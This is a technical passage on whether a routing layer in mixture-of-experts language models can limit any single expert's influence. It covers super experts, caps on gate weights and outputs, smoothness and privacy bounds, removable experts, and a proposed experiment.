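Removing the super experts cut attention to the first token by about 90%. That attention moved to other tokens, so the model added their information where it had learned to add nothing. Su and colleagues caused the same endless repetition by setting one weight to zero in each of the three experts.

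According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the newer models gpt-oss and MiMo-V2-Flash absorb unneeded attention in another way, through a learned term in the attention formula. Such models should need super experts less, so this dependence is probably a side effect of the usual attention formula rather than something every mixture of experts must have.

### Indispensable experts and experts that steer the answer

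The super experts' work on the first token seems necessary for the model to answer questions, but it doesn't seem to influence which answer the model gives, much like a computer's power cable. In these models, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so what the super experts add to the first token's hidden state is the same whether the question that follows is about algebra or history.

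Researchers could check this by replacing a super expert's output on the first token with its average over many texts. If the model still worked normally, it would need the expert only for a constant signal. Su and colleagues didn't run this test. Super experts also process other tokens, and could influence the answer there.

Su and colleagues found three experts with extreme outputs in Qwen3's last layer, but removing them left perplexity at 8.71. The experts with extreme outputs in that layer also varied with the type of text.

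StepFun's developers saw something similar in the later layers of their model during training. The outputs of one or two experts per layer grew explosively, while the typical expert's output stayed stable. They trace this partly to common word pairs, which an expert can learn to complete. If such an expert's output grows large enough to dominate the final hidden state, the model predicts the next token with near certainty. In that case a single expert largely determines the prediction, but an average over all text could hide its influence because even a common word pair makes up only a small share of the tokens. The problem was not visible in the training loss.

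### A bound for a single layer

A layer can limit how far one expert moves its output if it limits two numbers. Suppose that no gate weight exceeds $c$ and no expert's output is larger than $B$. If something replaces expert $i$'s output $E_i$ with another permitted output $E_i'$, the combined output changes by

$$\|g_i E_i' - g_i E_i\| \le g_i\big(\|E_i'\| + \|E_i\|\big) \le 2cB.$$

The worst case is a full-size output that flips to the opposite direction. The bound covers both faults and deliberate tampering, as long as the limits stay in force. Lasby and colleagues give the middle expression as the largest error from substituting one expert for another, without assuming a fixed $c$ or $B$.

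It also covers deletion, including the side effects that *RAZOR* describes. Let $r$ be the weighted average of the other selected experts' outputs, which can't be larger than $B$ either. If the gate weights add up to 1, the original output is $g_i E_i + (1 - g_i) r$. After the deletion, the next-ranked expert $m$ enters with a weight $g'$. This is at most $g_i$, because $m$ had the lower score. The change is

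$$g' E_m - g_i E_i + (g_i - g') r,$$

and its size is at most $g'B + g_i B + (g_i - g')B = 2 g_i B$, which is again no more than $2cB$.

The designers can't make $c$ as small as they like. If $k$ gate weights add up to 1, at least one of them is $1/k$ or more:

| Experts per token, $k$ | Lowest possible $c$ | Lowest possible bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $2B$ |
| 2 | 0.5 | $B$ |
| 8 | 0.125 | $0.25B$ |
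| 16 | 0.0625 | $0.125B$ |

A layer that selects a single expert this way gives no protection, since replacing that expert replaces the layer's whole routed output. Setting $c$ to exactly $1/k$ forces all the weights to be equal, so the router only selects the experts. Chen and Yao imposed equal weights on an already trained Qwen model, and its predictions clearly worsened. A model trained with equal weights would probably adapt, and a looser cap, such as 0.25 with eight experts, would still let the weights differ substantially. A shared expert needs its own cap, because in the simplest design it has a weight of 1.

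How much $2cB$ matters depends on the size of the hidden state. With $c = 0.25$ and $B = 4$, replacing one expert moves the hidden state by at most 2. If the hidden state has a size of 40, its direction turns by less than 3 degrees. Without a limit, an expert could add a contribution of size 400 to the same hidden state, and the next rescaling would shrink everything else to roughly a tenth of its former size. A limit relative to the size of the hidden state would therefore be more useful than a fixed $B$.

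For the last layer, the bound can be turned into a guarantee about the answer. The model scores the words $v$ and $w$ by multiplying the final hidden state by the vectors $u_v$ and $u_w$. If the final rescaling is ignored, replacing one expert cannot put $w$ ahead of $v$ when $v$'s score is higher by more than $2cB\,\|u_v - u_w\|$. For example, if the replacement can move the hidden state by at most 2 and $\|u_v - u_w\|$ is 1.5, any lead above 3 is enough. A lead of 3 makes $v$ about 20 times as likely as $w$.

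### From one layer to the whole model

For an expert in an earlier layer, the change passes through all the layers that follow. Suppose that layer $l$ changes its own contribution by at most $L_l$ times any change in its input. Since each layer adds its contribution to the running sum, the change at the end is at most

$$2cB \prod_l (1 + L_l).$$

With 40 later layers, the bound grows 45-fold if $L_l = 0.1$ and about 11 million-fold if $L_l = 0.5$. Real changes rarely grow this fast, because the formula assumes that every layer amplifies the change as much as it can, but the formula doesn't guarantee slower growth.

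Forcing each layer to amplify less greatly reduces a model's accuracy. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) reports experiments on ordinary transformers with a Lipschitz bound, a guaranteed limit on how much the whole model can amplify a change in its input. A model with 145 million parameters and a limit below 10 predicted 21% of tokens correctly on internet text. Matching the 39.4% of an unrestricted model required a limit of $10^{264}$, which is too large to offer any protection.

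A small change in the hidden state can also change which experts later routers select. In the earlier example, tokens at $(0.99, 1.01)$ and $(1.01, 0.99)$ are only 0.03 apart, but the first gets experts 1 and 2 and the second gets experts 2 and 3. If expert 1 outputs $(0.5, 0)$ and expert 3 outputs $(0, -4)$, the combined output jumps by about 2, some 70 times the change that caused it. With such jumps, no finite $L_l$ exists, so the product formula does not apply.

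Capping the size of each expert's output at $B$ limits the jumps in the layer's output. When one expert displaces another at a tie, both have the lowest gate weight among the selected experts, which is at most $1/k$, so the jump is at most $2B/k$. But a large enough change can displace all $k$ experts and move the layer's output by up to $2B$. In the worst case, replacing one expert in an early layer changes everything that the later layers add.

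Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, prove that a hidden state that drifts at random will eventually reach such a tie, and that the first one will almost certainly involve only two experts. To remove the jumps, they also run experts just below the cutoff, with a weight that fades smoothly to zero. This adds about half an expert per token on average. In a small language model with 16 experts, the change lowered perplexity from 35.52 to 34.35. On text altered to mislead the model, it lowered perplexity from 44.18 to 42.85, so the alteration still raised perplexity by about a quarter with or without the change. The method doesn't cap any expert's contribution.

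### Limits on output size in practice

StepFun's developers tried two ways to stop experts' values from exploding. Scaling down an expert's weight matrices whenever its values grew too large only delayed the explosion. Clipping the numbers inside each expert, just before its output matrix, kept the largest outputs under control in all layers. The training loss was indistinguishable with and without clipping, so a limit that prevents explosions seems to do little harm to training.

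Clipping an expert's internal numbers doesn't by itself limit the size of its output to $B$. If the expert has $m$ internal numbers and none can exceed $\tau$ in absolute value, its output can still be as large as $\|O\|\,\tau\sqrt{m}$, where $\|O\|$ is the largest factor by which the output matrix stretches any vector. The designers would have to limit that matrix too, or scale down any output larger than $B$.

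The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a gentler method, which adds a loss term that penalizes very large values in the hidden states. A very small penalty greatly reduced these values without harming the training loss. The penalty makes very large values less likely but sets no maximum, so an expert could still produce them on unfamiliar text.

These developers wanted numerical stability, which requires much looser limits than a cap on influence would. In Qwen3, a limit of 10 on every number in an expert's output would leave nearly all experts unchanged but rule out the super experts. Imposing the limit on the finished model would probably cause the same collapse as removing the super experts. A model trained with the limit would have to create its attention sinks in some other way.

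### Leaving experts out during training

Another approach is to train the model to cope without any particular expert. If training leaves an expert out on a fraction $q$ of the tokens it would receive, the average loss becomes

$$(1 - q)\,L_{\text{with}} + q\,L_{\text{without}}.$$

Suppose the expert is unavailable with probability $q = 0.1$. A model with a loss of 2.0 with the expert and 4.0 without it has an average loss of 2.2. A second model, with losses of 2.1 and 2.3, averages 2.12, so training favours it even though it is slightly worse when the expert is available.

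Cook and colleagues randomly switched off experts in this way, but only those with low gate weights, and this lowered accuracy by about 12 points. To reduce a dominant expert's influence, training would have to leave out experts with large contributions. Even that would only tend to reduce the influence, without guaranteeing a limit. It would also prepare the model only for an expert's removal, and a model that manages well without an expert may still fail when that expert produces a large wrong output.

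### Smoothness bounds

Other researchers have tried to prove that small changes to the input can't change a mixture's answer much. Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, did this for mixtures in which all the experts run. Their bound on the output's sensitivity has one part for the experts and one for the router. With two equally weighted experts, the router's part is

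$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,\big\|(f_1 - f_2)(s_1 - s_2)\big\|,$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the experts' outputs and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are their rows in the router matrix. The mixture is therefore least stable when the router is undecided between experts that disagree, which is also when a good choice matters most. When they tested image models with small, deliberately misleading changes to the pictures, the routing often changed a good deal, yet the models withstood the changes better than dense models with the same computation. They took this as a sign that many experts were redundant.

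Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, derived a similar bound and trained the experts to be less sensitive. On a standard set of small images, a model with four experts then correctly classified 69.1% of images altered to mislead it, compared with 53.7% after the usual training against such changes. But it correctly classified only 77.8% of unaltered images, compared with 92.1% for a model trained without such protection.

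These bounds limit how much the input can affect the output, but they don't limit how much an expert can. An expert that outputs the same enormous vector for every input would be perfectly smooth, and it could still determine every answer.

Zhang and colleagues' second design does cap one party's influence, although the parties are two complete models. It mixes the class probabilities of an ordinary model and a robust one, with fixed weights of $1 - \alpha$ and $\alpha$. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the ordinary model can shift the difference between two classes by at most $1 - \alpha$ against the robust model's choice. If the robust model's lead for its answer is $m$, the ordinary model can't overturn it as long as

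$$\alpha m > 1 - \alpha, \quad \text{or} \quad m > \frac{1 - \alpha}{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.7$, a lead of 0.43 is enough. After joint training at this setting, the two models got 92.3% of unaltered pictures and 74.6% of altered ones right. The guarantee is simple because the weights are fixed, the outputs are bounded, and no layers follow. The method requires running two models instead of one, and its fixed weights can't adapt to each input.

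### Differential privacy on the gate

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for limiting how much one piece of data can affect a result. Akretche, LeBlanc and Marchand (2024), in *Tighter Risk Bounds for Mixtures of Experts*, apply it to a gate that draws one expert at random. With $g_i(x)$ for the probability of drawing expert $i$ on input $x$, they require

$$g_i(x) \le e^{\epsilon} g_i(x') \quad \text{for all inputs } x \text{ and } x'.$$

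At $\epsilon = 0$, the gate has to ignore the input, and higher values let the input matter more. The condition makes it possible to prove limits on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. In tests with 100 simple experts, the right amount of restriction often helped a little. On a dataset of advertisements, the loss on new cases was 0.038 without the condition, 0.032 at $\epsilon = 2$, and 0.131 at $\epsilon = 0.5$, where the gate could hardly tell inputs apart.

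The condition limits how much the input affects the choice of expert, but not how much the chosen expert affects the output. A gate that gave one expert a probability of 99% on every input would satisfy it, even at $\epsilon = 0$. Whichever expert the gate draws supplies the layer's whole output, as in any layer with $k = 1$.

### Experts that can be removed

Another kind of protection is being able to remove an expert entirely. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) presents a language model that organizations can contribute to without handing over their data. Each organization starts from the same public model and trains one expert and one router row on its own data, keeping all the public parts frozen. The experts can then be combined without joint training. The full model has eight experts, one public and seven for domains such as news, mathematics and code, and runs four of them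 per token.

Deleting an expert and its router row removes everything the model learned from that organization's data, because nothing else depended on it. This isn't possible in an ordinary mixture of experts, since all its parts train together. The removal is complete only if the developers skip an optional last step, tuning all the router rows together on public text. That tuning lets each expert affect the other rows, so deleting an expert afterwards would not remove all of its influence.

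When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but hardly changed on other tasks. They also measured what share of documents from the mathematics data each model could reproduce nearly word for word. The share was 0.1% for the public model, 1.6% for the mathematics expert's own model, and 0.7% for the combined model with that expert.

The loss in quality is moderate. In a smaller version with four experts, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 over 24 tasks. An unrestricted mixture trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same computation and 51.5 with twice as much. Without the frozen public model as a common reference point during training, FlexOlmo's average fell to 38.8.

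Removing an expert is all or nothing, though. While it remains in the model, nothing caps its output, and the router can give it most of the weight on a token. Someone also has to notice that the expert is doing harm before they can remove it.

### Why a vote or a median doesn't work

When several instruments measure the same thing, taking the median protects against a faulty one. If three experts with the same job output 5.0, 5.1 and 300, the median is 5.1 and the third expert has almost no influence. But suppose that three experts do different jobs and each writes to its own part of the hidden state:

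| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Expert 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Expert 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Sum | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The median discards all three useful contributions because each is an outlier relative to the other experts' outputs. A vote fails for the same reason, since any two experts' outputs match only where neither makes a change. Experts in a language model mostly seem to supply parts of an answer, so such rules would do the most damage where the experts are most specialized.

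Averaging the experts has a milder form of this problem. Lasby and colleagues analysed what happens when someone merges two experts into one fixed average. With $\rho$ for the first expert's share of the pair's weight on a given token, $a$ for its share in the average, and $\Delta$ for the difference between the two outputs, the squared error on that token is

$$(g_1 + g_2)^2 \, (\rho - a)^2 \, \|\Delta\|^2.$$

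The router's control over each expert's influence disappears only if the experts are identical or the router always mixes them in the same proportion. Shi and colleagues' comparisons support this. On mathematics, their mathematics specialist scored 50.4 by itself and FlexOlmo scored 50.7. Averaging the specialists' parameters gave 17.5, and a weighted average of their output probabilities gave 21.2.

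Voting would work if the model had several copies of each expert, trained separately so that they didn't share faults. Outvoting $f$ faulty copies takes $2f + 1$ copies in total, so outvoting one takes three. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, three copies of every expert would raise the total from 30.5 billion parameters to about 88 billion, and the active parameters from 3.3 billion to 6.9 billion. With the original number of parameters, each layer would have room for only 42 different experts instead of 128. Since Li and colleagues found that quality keeps improving as the number of experts grows, this reduction would probably make the model noticeably worse.

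Current models have some spare capacity. Lasby and colleagues deleted half of the experts in Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi K2, and accuracy on writing code fell by at most 2 percentage points. But they deleted the experts that contributed least. Being able to delete many experts for one kind of task doesn't mean that other experts could replace the important ones, and evidently none can replace the super experts.

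### Testing a model with a stated cap

Nobody seems to have trained a large language model with stated values of $c$ and $B$ and then measured each expert's influence. Doing so would settle most of the question. The experiment would compare two models that are identical except that one has caps on the gate weights and on output size relative to the running sum. The caps would have to cover shared experts, and both models would need a built-in outlet for unneeded attention so that the capped one doesn't fail merely because it can't create attention sinks.

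They would then go through the experts one at a time and replace each one's output on the tokens it receives, using several replacements:

- zero, which shows whether the model can do without the expert
- the expert's average output, which shows whether the model needs more from it than a constant signal
- the expert's output on an unrelated token, which shows how far a plausible mistake changes the prediction
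- the permitted output that most favours some particular wrong word, which gives the nearest thing to a worst case.

For each replacement, researchers would record $I$ and the model's accuracy on long answers, since perplexity alone would have missed much of the damage in DeepSeek-R1. They should report the most influential experts separately, because an average over 6,144 experts would hide three exceptional ones.

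If the highest influence in the capped model were much lower and its predictions were about as good, a routing layer could limit a single expert's influence with an acceptable loss in prediction quality. The caps might instead work only in the last few layers, while replacements in early layers still changed the answer through their effects on later layers. Limiting one expert's influence would then require changes to the whole network, because no rule inside a single routing layer would be enough.
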